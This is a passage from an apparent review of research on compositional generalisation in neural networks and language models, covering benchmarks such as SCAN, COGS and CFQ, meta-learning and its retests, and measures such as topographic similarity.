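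One would expect this if networks generalise through similarity between constituents. Whatever the network learned about "run twice" could carry over to "look twice", but the vector for "jump" was almost at right angles to those for the other verbs, much like "mango" and the colours in Phillips's example. The cosines don't prove that this caused the failure, because the unusual training data for "jump" could have produced both the isolated vector and the wrong answers.

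Lake and Baroni accepted that the network may have had too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. When they added 8 different combinations with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it rose to 88.4%. A learner that had learned the rule for "twice" should not have needed so many examples. Even the network that did well on "turn left" failed on "jump right and turn left", though it translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly.

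Later work questioned whether SCAN measures what it should. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) used new splits in which the network has already seen every word in other combinations, as in "jump around right", and has to exploit the symmetry between "left" and "right". According to Hupkes and colleagues, the networks did not learn to do this systematically. In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings, Baroni and colleagues reversed the task, so the network had to recover the command from the actions. They found that networks that do well on SCAN do not necessarily do well on the reversed version.

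### Familiar words in new roles

SCAN covers very little of English grammar. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, tested a wider range of constructions by having networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

\*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

The numbers are the positions of the words, counted from zero, and the asterisk marks a noun with "the". The theme is the thing that undergoes the action. In training, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject. One of the test sentences is "The baby liked the hedgehog", where the network has to put the hedgehog in the role of theme:

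\*baby(x₁); \*hedgehog(x₄); like.agent(x₂, x₁) AND like.theme(x₂, x₄)

Kim and Linzen trained networks on 24,155 examples and tested them on 21 kinds of new combination, with 1,000 sentences for each. They compared two LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with a transformer, the design behind today's language models. All three got 96–99% right on new sentences of familiar kinds. On the new combinations, the transformer averaged 35%, the LSTM that reads in one direction 32%, and the LSTM that reads in both directions 16%. Retraining the same network with different random starting weights and a different order of examples could change its score considerably.

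In 18 of the 21 kinds, the sentence structure is familiar and only one word's place in it is new, as with the hedgehog. Kim and Linzen call this lexical generalisation. The other three kinds require structural generalisation, where the structure itself is new. For example, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appeared only as objects in training, but the networks then had to translate "The cake on the table burned". They also had to handle phrases and clauses nested three to twelve levels deep after training on at most two. Accuracy on these three kinds was zero or close to it. Giving the networks 100 examples of each new word instead of one helped with lexical generalisation, but more examples of "hedgehog" would not teach a network a new sentence structure.

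### How different are the test combinations?

For SCAN and COGS, the designers chose by hand which combinations to keep out of training. Daniel Keysers and colleagues looked for a way to measure how far the combinations in a test differ from those in training. Their dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), pairs English questions with database queries. One example from *-CFQ* (2020) is "Which art director of [Stepping Sisters 1932] was a parent of [Imre Sándorházi]?" A program generates each question from a set of rules and records which ones it used. Individual rules are called atoms, and combinations of rules compounds.

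The divergence between the training and test data is

1 − Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of atom or compound k in the training data and the test data. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have nothing in common. For example, suppose the training data consists equally of red squares and blue circles, and the test data equally of red circles and blue squares. Each colour and shape is equally common in both sets, so the atom divergence is 0, but the sets share no compounds, so the compound divergence is 1.

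Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.1 for compounds, so whether a compound occurs in training matters much more than how often it does so. If red circles and blue squares each made up 1% of the training data, the compound divergence would fall from 1 to about 0.32. For the hardest tests, they chose splits that maximise compound divergence while keeping atom divergence small.

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) reports that the accuracy of all the networks it tested fell steeply as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, while the difference in length between training and test items accounted for only 11–22%. Individual rules were about equally common in both sets, so this is strong evidence that the new combinations made the test hard. Kim and Linzen object that a split chosen this way need not correspond to any meaningful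 linguistic difference. Researchers can use it to find out that a network has trouble with new combinations, but not which kind of rule the network has failed to learn.

### Five tests on one language

Hupkes and colleagues argued that researchers had been using "compositional" for several different abilities, and designed a separate test for each. Their artificial language consists of instructions for editing strings of letters. For example, "repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C. "Swap" exchanges the first and last letters and "append" joins two strings, so "append swap F G H , repeat I J" gives H G F I J I J.

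They trained an LSTM, a transformer and a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words in small windows. The table gives the scores of the LSTM and the transformer. The convolutional network mostly scored between them.

| Test | What it measures | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary accuracy | correct answers to new instructions | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| systematicity | correct answers with new pairs of functions | 0.53 | 0.72 |
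| productivity | correct answers to longer instructions | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| substitutivity | same answer after replacing a word with a synonym | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| localism | same answer when the network has to work out the parts first | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| overgeneralisation | applying a rule to exceptions during training | 0.68 | 0.88 |

For the systematicity test, Hupkes and colleagues removed from training every instruction in which "swap" came directly before "repeat", and did the same for three other pairs of functions. The functions in each pair could still occur together with something between them. The transformer's accuracy fell from 92% to 72%, a much milder failure than in SCAN's "jump" test. One likely reason is that the transformer had seen each function next to many others, whereas the networks in the SCAN test had seen "jump" only on its own.

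In a harder version of the substitutivity test, one of the two synonyms occurred only in very short instructions. The transformer gave the same answer for both words 90% of the time, compared with 60% for the LSTM. A network can therefore sometimes learn that two words mean the same thing even when they occur in different contexts.

The localism result is the most relevant to how the networks reached their answers. If a network already answers a long instruction by first working out its parts, making it do so explicitly should not change its answer. The transformer got 92% of ordinary instructions right, but its answers with and without this explicit procedure agreed only 54% of the time. Its usual method therefore differed from the step-by-step procedure that defines the language.

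### Practice on many small languages

In most of these experiments, researchers trained a network on one language and hoped it would discover the rules. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) instead gave a network practice at learning new languages, a method they call meta-learning for compositionality.

Each language translates nonsense words into rows of coloured discs. In the one they used to compare the network with people, "dax" means a red disc, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Three other words are functions:

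- "dax fep" means red red red, because "fep" repeats the disc before it three times.
- "wif blicket dax" means green red green, because "blicket" puts the first disc on both sides of the second.
- "dax kiki lug" means blue red, because "kiki" reverses the order of the two things it joins.

The functions can also combine, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue green red green. A fourth colour word, "zup", appears only on its own in the examples, like "jump" in SCAN, but the test includes combinations that contain it.

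Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on 100,000 such languages, each with four colour words and three randomly generated functions. For each language, the network received one input containing 14 translated examples and a new phrase to translate. Word meanings changed from one language to the next, so memorising that "dax" is red would not have helped, and the network had to learn to work out meanings from the examples. Its weights stayed fixed after training, so it had to learn each new language from the examples in its input.

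Twenty-five people learned the test language from the same 14 examples and answered 80.7% of the questions correctly. The network was right 82.4% of the time when Lake and Baroni sampled its answers from its own probabilities, and 100% of the time when they took its most probable answers. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%.

The close match in average scores is less impressive because Lake and Baroni trained the network to make human errors. During training, they sometimes replaced the correct answer with a typical human error, such as translating each word into exactly one disc, about as often as people made such errors. A symbolic model with the correct rules and the same error tendencies predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. The perfect score is better evidence that the network can learn the rules, but unlike people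 in the experiment, the network needed practice on thousands of similar languages.

Lake and Baroni also adapted the method to SCAN and COGS by repeatedly swapping the meanings of words of the same type during training. The table compares the resulting model with a transformer of the same design trained in the ordinary way.

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" in combinations | 0.73% | 99.78% |
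| SCAN, "around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0% | 99.94% |
| COGS, 18 lexical kinds | 93.92% | 99.13% |

The gain on the "jump" test is very large, but exchanging words of the same type also gives the network the evidence that the original test left out, namely that "jump" works like "walk". Meta-learning did not help with long commands in SCAN or the three structural kinds in COGS, where the network got every item wrong.

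Kim and Linzen's transformer averaged 35% over all 21 kinds of generalization in COGS. It got almost nothing right on three of them, so its average on the others, the lexical kinds, was about 41%. Three years later, an ordinary transformer trained without meta-learning scored 94% on the lexical kinds. Much of the failure in 2020 must therefore have come from the details of the network and its training, rather than from a basic inability of transformers to use familiar words in new roles.

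### Retesting the meta-learned network

Lake and Baroni presented their results as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that neural networks do not explain systematicity. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) examined how new the test languages were. In 179 of the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside for checking the network during training, the three functions had already appeared together in training, and only the words and colours were changed.

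The network did badly on some of these languages. On the worst, it got 41% right and confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice". The only example with "twice" also contained "thrice" and showed six discs, so a learner had to work out that the word for "twice" was doubling a group of three.

Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the released network that Lake and Baroni trained only on correct answers. They kept the 14 examples from the comparison with people, generated 100 random phrases to translate, and tried each phrase with every assignment of colours to words. The network translated 51 phrases correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

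Goodale and Mascarenhas examined one phrase, which in plain English would be "red surround yellow after yellow thrice". Yellow here stands for the colour whose word occurred only on its own. The correct answer is three yellow discs followed by red, yellow and red. The network gave this answer 46% of the time across all assignments of colours. They call the phrase a minor variation on one that the network had translated successfully, "yellow surround yellow after yellow thrice". But the correct answer to that second phrase is six yellow discs, so the network could get it right without putting the colours in the right order.

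The network translated the phrase correctly 62% of the time when the held-out colour was green, but only 16% of the time when it was yellow. This difference is harder to excuse, because the rules are the same for every colour and a learner that had understood them would not do worse with yellow. Brenden Lake suggested in correspondence that the order of the examples might be the cause. Shuffling them raised the overall score to 64%, but the scores for different held-out colours still ranged from 41% to 76%. Lake and Baroni do not appear to have published a reply to the retest.

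Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the meaning of "thrice". They had trained the network on functions that turn a single disc into between two and eight discs. It failed to learn a function that repeats a disc nine times, or one that leaves it as a single disc. When they trained a new version without any functions that produce four discs, it could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times, although its training included functions that produce three and five. They expect people would find this easy, but they did not test any.

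*Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain these failures. The team trained their own version of the transformer, which scored 95.2% on the languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside. It had learned to stop after eight discs, the length of the longest answer in training. Even when it was given the first eight discs of a longer answer correctly, it stopped with a probability of at least 98%. It had also learned that a function produces at least two discs, so it usually gave two when the correct answer was one.

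The stopping rule may explain a disagreement between the two retests. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that accuracy fell steadily as the number of repetitions rose from two to eight, but Willkomm and colleagues found that it stayed above 93% when the phrase contained only one function, applied to single discs. Goodale and Mascarenhas used the original test phrases, some of which combine several functions. If "thrice" became "six times" in the all-yellow phrase, the correct answer would be nine discs, too long for the network even though six repetitions are within the range it had practised.

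Lake and Baroni had already acknowledged that their method should work only when a new language resembles those in training, so failures on nine repetitions are not surprising. More seriously, Willkomm and colleagues also found failures on combinations of functions that the network had practised. They gave it examples of a function f that reverses the order of its two arguments and a function g that preserves it, including examples that used both. The network could repeat every example and translate phrases with f three times in a row. But when f came first in the list of rules, whose order determines how to group the phrase, it got every phrase with f, g and f wrong. In about 80% of cases it answered as if all three functions were f.

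To check whether the parts were the problem, Willkomm and colleagues had the network translate the inner part of the phrase, then the outer part with the inner one already worked out. It got both right in 98.8% of cases. The network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers showed the same pattern, so training on human errors cannot explain it.

The network nevertheless did more than memorise complete functions. In another test, Willkomm and colleagues paired a familiar type of function with patterns of seven discs that training had used only with other types. The network scored 95% on these new pairings and 96% on familiar ones. But it scored between 13% and 45% when the function word stood in an unfamiliar position, took three arguments or ignored one of its two arguments. They conclude that the network recombines familiar patterns and does not learn rules in general. That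 conclusion fits both the successes and the failures, though nobody knows how people would do on the same tests.

### Facts that were never combined

Combining two facts is another kind of composition. Someone who knows that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 can work out when Barack's wife was born. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether small transformers can do this with facts they have learned separately.

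In a study by He and colleagues, each of 2,000 invented entities had 20 relations to others, which makes 40,000 facts. The network learned all of them as single facts. It also practised two-step questions, but the researchers kept 2,000 of the facts out of these. They then tested the network on two-step questions about those 2,000 facts, which it had never combined with others.

Standard transformers usually fail such tests. A transformer processes its input in a series of layers, and the answer to the first step, such as Michelle, emerges only after several of them. The later layers have to use that answer to look up the second fact, but they may not have learned to recognise Michelle in this form. Here the same part needs the same representation wherever it occurs, so the vector for Michelle as the answer to one question has to work as the vector for Michelle at the start of the next.

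He and colleagues therefore used a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can look up both facts with the same weights. It learned its training questions in about 100,000 steps but took about a million to become reliably accurate on the new combinations, a late improvement called grokking. He and colleagues translated the network's internal vectors into the entities they most resembled, and found that the network had begun to identify the intermediate entity long before it could use that entity to get the final answer.

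He and colleagues shortened the training by adding questions that paired each held-out fact with a familiar one, once as the first step and once as the second. The network could then combine two held-out facts within about 300,000 training steps, and it still identified the intermediate entity along the way. When they added only questions with the held-out fact as the second step, the network reached high accuracy without reliably identifying that entity, so its correct answers did not show that it was combining the facts in the intended way.

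The difference mattered when the networks had to learn 2,000 new facts. A network that had learned to find the intermediate entity could often use a new fact as the first step of a question straight away. When the new fact was the second step, the network still found the right intermediate entity but needed much more training to give the final answer. The network without this intermediate step memorised the new facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones.

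## What do such tests show about large language models?

A held-out combination test depends on knowing which combinations were in a network's training data. Lake and Baroni knew that "jump twice" was not in theirs, because they controlled all the training data. Large language models first learn to predict text drawn from much of the web, a stage called pretraining. That text almost certainly includes "jump" next to "twice", and "hedgehog" as the object of a verb. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this problem "combination leakage".

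The tests themselves are also online, so models may be trained on them. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) reports that C4, a collection of web text used to train Google's T5 model, contained the test questions of several benchmarks, copied from the code-sharing site GitHub. Outsiders cannot check the best models for this problem because companies keep the training data secret.

A network may not need to combine anything to get a new combination right. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on chains of string operations, such as sorting the letters or picking the most frequent one. These two operations give the same result in either order, so a network that has learned one order can reuse that answer for the other. Networks that gave their answers directly got 70% of new chains right when every test chain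 had an equivalent in training, but only 4% when none did. When the operations were random letter-for-letter substitutions, where different chains almost never have the same effect, the networks got none right.

Pruthi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, to predict what short programs output. Its accuracy rose substantially on functions for which the training data included other programs, but only slightly on functions absent from training. Peng, Uselis and colleagues found the same problem in CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions. In a synthetic test in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, its accuracy fell when the pairings of properties and objects were new.

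### Invented words and rules

One way to avoid leakage is to use words that the model cannot have seen. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports that replacing words in compositional tests sharply lowered the scores of pretrained models, but not those of models without pretraining. This suggests that leakage had inflated the original scores.

An earlier experiment of this kind, which tested T5 on COGS, suggests a second cause: invented words are harder for the model to handle, whether or not their role is new. When a word had to take a new role, T5 got 96% of sentences right with the original English words and 74–80% with invented ones such as "bahufowu". With the invented words, its accuracy also fell from 97% to 70–78% on sentences where the word kept its role from training.

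A harsher version of the same experiment gave each word a new random vector instead of a new spelling. T5 then got 79% right in familiar roles but only 37% in new ones, so here the new combination was clearly the problem. A smaller T5 scored 33% in new roles after full pretraining but 87% with no pretraining. Perhaps the pretrained network relied on where word vectors normally lie, and so had trouble using a word with an unusual vector, like "mango" in Phillips's example.

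Newer tests explain the invented material in the prompt. In *DecompSR* (2025), a test of spatial reasoning, the prompt gave five example stories in both nonsense words and English, but did not translate individual words. On one-step questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 99% in English and 37% in nonsense words. The reasoning model o4-mini, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, scored 99% and 51%. On questions that needed two or more steps, performance in nonsense words fell to the level of guessing. But one-step questions don't require combining steps, so the low scores on them indicate that the models had mostly failed to learn the words. Their failure on longer questions is therefore poor evidence about their ability to combine steps.

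*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses invented rules instead of invented words. In one puzzle, a certain shape makes an object rotate, a certain colour makes it move one cell to the right, and a certain neighbour makes it grow to the left. The model sees twelve examples of the rules applied singly and in pairs, then must apply all three at once. A transformer with 5.7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, far outperformed GPT-4o, o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. It had trained on more than 80,000 puzzles of this type using Lake and Baroni's meta-learning method, whereas the language models had only the prompt. The result shows how much a small network can learn from the right practice, but it is not a fair comparison between the two kinds of model.

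### Asking for the rule

Xu and colleagues show a model all the examples, without splitting them into training and test data, and ask it for a program that describes the underlying rule. Each input is a string of four letters, with two possible letters in each position, so there are 16 strings. Each output is a 4 × 4 grid of dots and asterisks, and each letter controls four cells.

A program that captures this structure needs eight entries, one for each possible letter, and each entry links one letter to four cells. Counting letters and cells, its size is 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A program that simply lists all the strings with their grids has size 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Each wrong output adds another 20. The score is

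100 × (320 − size) / (320 − 40)

where sizes below 40 or above 320 count as 40 or 320. The table shows average scores for some of the models, all released in 2024 or early 2025. The columns differ in which four cells each letter controls.

| Model | A row | A 2 × 2 block | A column | Random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96 | 57 | 27 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 43 | 30 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
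| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85 | 48 | 15 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule is equally compositional in all four columns, but the models found it much more easily when a letter controlled cells next to each other in the prompt's text. Poor programming skill does not explain the low scores. When Xu and colleagues described the random arrangement in words, the four models they checked, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, turned it into a correct program at least 98% of the time.

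The score may not measure the same thing as a held-out test. Xu and colleagues also gave models half the examples and asked for missing grids. With rows, Alibaba's Qwen-Max got every grid right, although its programs scored only 47. With blocks, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 got 87% of the grids right, but its programs scored 2. A model can evidently use a pattern it does not write down. A program that lists all 16 examples also reproduces them perfectly, so a model may choose that safe option even if it has noticed a pattern. The method removes the need for unseen combinations, but a model may still do better on patterns that resemble its training data.

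### What the usual tests leave out

Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, argue that most tests are too simple in at least one of three ways. The parts may hardly affect one another, the new items may differ mainly in length, or the input may already specify which actions to combine. SCAN has the third fault because a command such as "jump twice and turn left" specifies the actions and their order. Qi and colleagues say the same of Compositional-ARC.

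In Qi and colleagues' own test, TranSGrid, a network is given two 6 × 6 boards of digits and has to find a series of moves that turns the first into the second. A move might shift a row, swap two columns or rotate a 2 × 2 block, so later moves can hide or undo the effects of earlier ones. They trained seven transformers on 30 million examples with up to nine moves. The largest, with 88 million parameters, solved 79.6% of an ordinary held-out test set but 55.3% of TranSGrid, which includes many series of moves that mostly cancel out. It solved 15.8% of the hardest third. The gap also appeared on solutions of nine moves or fewer, so length doesn't fully explain it.

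When the moves affected separate parts of the board, the largest network's score rose to 78.4%, almost the same as on the ordinary test. Giving the network every move except the last raised its score to only 65.3%, or to 78.4% when one correct answer in eight attempts was enough. Qi and colleagues conclude that either change makes TranSGrid about as easy as an ordinary test, but the second result supports this only when the network gets eight attempts. Predicting one move is also easier than predicting a whole series. Because these were small networks trained from scratch, the experiment is a criticism of the tests and doesn't measure language models. A model that does well on SCAN may still be unable to work out for itself which parts to combine.

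### Rewarding whole answers

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to predict the correct answer one piece at a time. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) added a stage of reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes eight complete answers to each question and receives a reward for correct ones. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two models released in 2024.

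| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded | Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | Qwen 2.5 7B, rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

These tests are public, so the models may have seen some of the test items in training. That could have raised some of the scores, but it cannot explain why the models did so badly on longer commands.

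A more detailed reward, which gave credit for correct parts and correct patterns, raised Llama's accuracy on the longer commands to 23.4%. But the model seems to have gained little new ability. In a separate comparison on these commands, the fine-tuned model got 11.0% right with one attempt, and the model trained with the reward got 23.9%. With ten attempts, the scores were 23.8% and 24.4%. The fine-tuned model could already produce most of the same correct answers, and the reward made them more likely on the first attempt.

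Rewarding a model for single skills does not reliably teach it to combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to update data structures, for example by inserting an item into a list. Training on single updates made the models better at those but helped little with sequences of updates, while training on sequences usually helped with both. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately nearly always failed on problems that needed both.

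Models do better on new combinations once they have trained on others. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, rewarded models for building arithmetic expressions that reach a target number. The models then used expression shapes absent from training, but remained weak on shapes with most of the operations nested on the right, such as 5 − (8 ÷ (3 + 1)).

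Researchers still disagree about whether a model needs such examples at the start. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five algebra problems only if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. The paper notes that this conflicts with a 2025 result in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it had learned only separately. In SCAN, a network that had failed on "jump" improved greatly after training on a few dozen combinations containing the word, which would fit a need for a few initial examples.

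### Writing down the steps

A model may correctly name John Boyne as the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and give his birth year as 1971, yet fail when asked for the birth year of the book's author. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* measures how often this happens using the compositionality gap, which is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those where it gets both single steps right. In 2025 tests on four kinds of question, the gap was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, and 39% for one with 405 billion.

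Reasoning models had smaller gaps. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model. It was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI has not published enough about its two models to show that the written steps caused the whole difference between them.

Writing the steps down should help with the second step, which *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) identifies as the bottleneck. In that step, the later layers have to use the intermediate answer, as in the question about Barack's wife. If the model writes "John Boyne", the name becomes part of its input, and the network can process it from the first layer like any other name. Another remedy is to train the network to map each intermediate entity to itself, so that the entity's vector as an answer comes to resemble its vector as an input.

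Pruthi and colleagues directly compared the two ways of answering. Their small transformers that learned to write every intermediate result were almost perfect on new chains of the usual length, even with the random substitutions on which the networks that answered directly got nothing right. But the transformers that wrote out the steps did worse when operations appeared in positions that had been rare in training, and when chains were much longer or shorter than the training chains.

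### Software that divides the task

Familiar parts can also interfere with one another when a model has to deal with them all at once. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) tests models on web tasks assembled from familiar modules. When the number of components rose from three to eight, the success rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 85% to 19%, and that of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, from 97% to 46%. If each component were equally hard and failed independently, the rates for eight components would be

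0.85^(8/3) ≈ 65% and 0.97^(8/3) ≈ 92%

so accumulated errors explain only a small part of the decline. With the method that the paper proposes, which gives the models simpler environments to work in, the success rates were 61% and 88%. That is close to what independent failures would produce.

In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) studied software that lets a model call itself. The software stores a long input outside the model's prompt. The model writes code that cuts the input into pieces, sends them to copies of itself and combines their answers. Each copy gets a short problem of a familiar kind, even if the whole task is new.

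On eight difficult benchmarks, mostly with very long inputs, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B averaged 30.5 points on its own and 46.1 inside this software. Training it to use the software raised the average to 58.5. The practice tasks, built by a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, required the same strategies as the benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on shorter tasks of other kinds raised the average only to 48.5, so the skill of dividing up a problem did not transfer easily to new kinds of problem.

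Zhang and colleagues also joined tasks into chains of four, where the model had to solve each task to unlock the next. They chose tasks that the trained model solved 97.5% of the time, so if failures were independent, it would complete about 90% of the chains. The trained model completed 55.2% when it worked through the chain in one go, and 77.5% after it had learned to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself. The original Qwen3.8-27B was much less reliable on the single tasks. It completed 19.3% of the chains, and only 9.9% after it had also learned to pass tasks on.

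Whether such successes show that the network is compositional depends on which part of the system combined the pieces. A loop that applies the same instruction to every piece, whatever it contains, is the kind of rule that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a mind must have, but here the rule is in code run by an ordinary computer. The increase from 30.5 to 46.1 came from adding this software to an unchanged network, so it is best credited to the larger system. The increase from 46.1 to 58.5 can be credited to the network, because only its weights changed. It learned to write better programs for dividing the work, which is a real ability to recognise parts, though each copy of the network could still treat its piece as an unanalysed whole.

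Zhang and colleagues describe modern language models as still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. They cite, among other evidence, the compositionality gap, which was measured on models from 2025 and earlier. They ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, only inside the software and as a reference, so their results don't show how well it solves such problems unaided. The failures of GPT-4o or o4-mini therefore don't show the limits of current models.

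### Correct answers by different routes

A model can correctly answer two questions of the same form but process them differently. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* examines this in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by translating its internal state at each layer into the words it most resembles. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of a word, the English opposite usually appeared before the Spanish word. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the year appeared without any detectable trace of the director.

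Across tasks, traces of the intermediate answer were only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22) and more closely related to the geometry of the vectors (r² = 0.65). The model tended to skip the intermediate answer when adding one fixed vector to the question's embedding brought it close to the final answer. The method can miss information in another form, so a missing trace does not prove that the model never represented the intermediate answer. However, a second method and an experiment that altered the model's internal states supported the distinction between computing the intermediate answer and skipping it.

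Correct answers to new combinations rule out plain memorisation only if neither the combination nor its result occurred in training. Even then, they do not show whether the network used a separate vector for each part, used a shortcut that works for a whole family of questions, or relied on writing out steps. They also do not show which representations are close together. A model could name the colour and shape of every new object correctly even if its vector for a red square were no closer to the one for a red circle than to the one for a blue circle.

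## How is compositional structure in an embedding measured?

Researchers find out which representations lie close together by measuring the vectors themselves. The most common measure, topographic similarity, comes from the study of how languages evolve. In *Understanding Linguistic Evolution by Visualizing the Emergence of Topographic Mappings*, Brighton and Kirby (2006) describe a language as a mapping from meanings to signals in which similar meanings tend to have similar signals. For example, "large olive pike" and "large olive tench" have similar meanings and share two of their three words.

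Brighton and Kirby simulated a chain of learners, each of whom heard only a sample of the previous learner's language. Meanings and signals were both points in a square. The first language paired meanings with signals at random, but after many generations neighbouring meanings had neighbouring signals. The learners worked out new signals from the three nearest examples they had heard, which makes this result more likely. Compositionality in this model means that neighbouring meanings have neighbouring signals, which Brighton and Kirby concede is a crude description of language.

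### Correlating distances

Brighton, Smith and Kirby (2005), in *Language as an evolutionary system*, give a formula. For each pair of items i, let mᵢ be the number of parts in which the two items differ and sᵢ the distance between their representations. Topographic similarity is the correlation between the two:

Σ (mᵢ − m̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ (mᵢ − m̄)² × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² )

where m̄ and s̄ are the averages over all pairs. For written signals, Brighton and colleagues set sᵢ to the number of letters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one signal into the other. For embeddings, sᵢ can be the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the vectors. Many recent papers correlate the ranks of the distances instead of the distances themselves.

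The formula is based on the shared-part criterion. "John walked" and "Mary walked" share part of their meaning, so their signals in a compositional language should also share a part. Brighton and colleagues expect a score near 1 for such a language and near 0 for one that gives every meaning an unrelated signal.

The measure requires a researcher to know the parts of every item and choose a distance. The formula counts every difference equally, so red differs from orange as much as from blue.

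A simple code for the four coloured shapes puts the red square at (2, 2), the red circle at (2, 0), the blue square at (0, 2) and the blue circle at (0, 0). Swapping the vectors of the two circles puts the red circle at (0, 0) and the blue circle at (2, 0). The table gives the distances before and after the swap.

| Pair | Parts that differ | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| red square, red circle | 1 | 2 | 2.83 |
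| red square, blue square | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| blue square, blue circle | 1 | 2 | 2.83 |
| red square, blue circle | 2 | 2.83 | 2 |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | 2.83 | 2 |

Before the exchange, the distance depends only on how many parts differ, and the correlation is 1. Afterwards it is −0.5.

The exchange loses no information. The second number is still 2 for squares and 0 for circles, and an item is red if its two numbers are equal and blue if they are not. A linear probe would fail to recover the colour, because no straight line separates (2, 2) and (0, 0) from (0, 2) and (2, 0), but a slightly more flexible probe would succeed.

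Recovering the parts is easy with four items, since any four different vectors allow it. But the exchanged code also follows a general rule. Let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and s be 1 for square and −1 for circle. Every vector is then

(1 + cs, 1 + s)

This is a compositional code by van Gelder's functional definition, because one procedure builds each whole from its parts and another recovers the parts. But it fails the shared-part criterion, because the red square is now closer to the blue circle than to the red circle. Topographic similarity therefore measures whether shared parts bring vectors closer together, which isn't required for a code to be compositional.

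The measure is also stricter than the criterion. Multiplying the second number in the original code by three still leaves the red square closer to the red circle (a distance of 6) than to the blue circle (6.32). But the correlation falls to 0.56, because pairs that differ in one part are either 2 or 6 apart, depending on which part differs. To score 1, a code must satisfy the criterion and also give colour and shape equal weight.

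### What counts as a high score?

Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, had two language models develop a code without changing either model's weights. One model described a four-letter string in a message of twelve binary symbols, and the other had to pick the string out of eight. The obvious code, which uses three symbols for each letter, is perfectly regular, but its topographic similarity is only about 0.50 because changing one letter can change one, two or three symbols.

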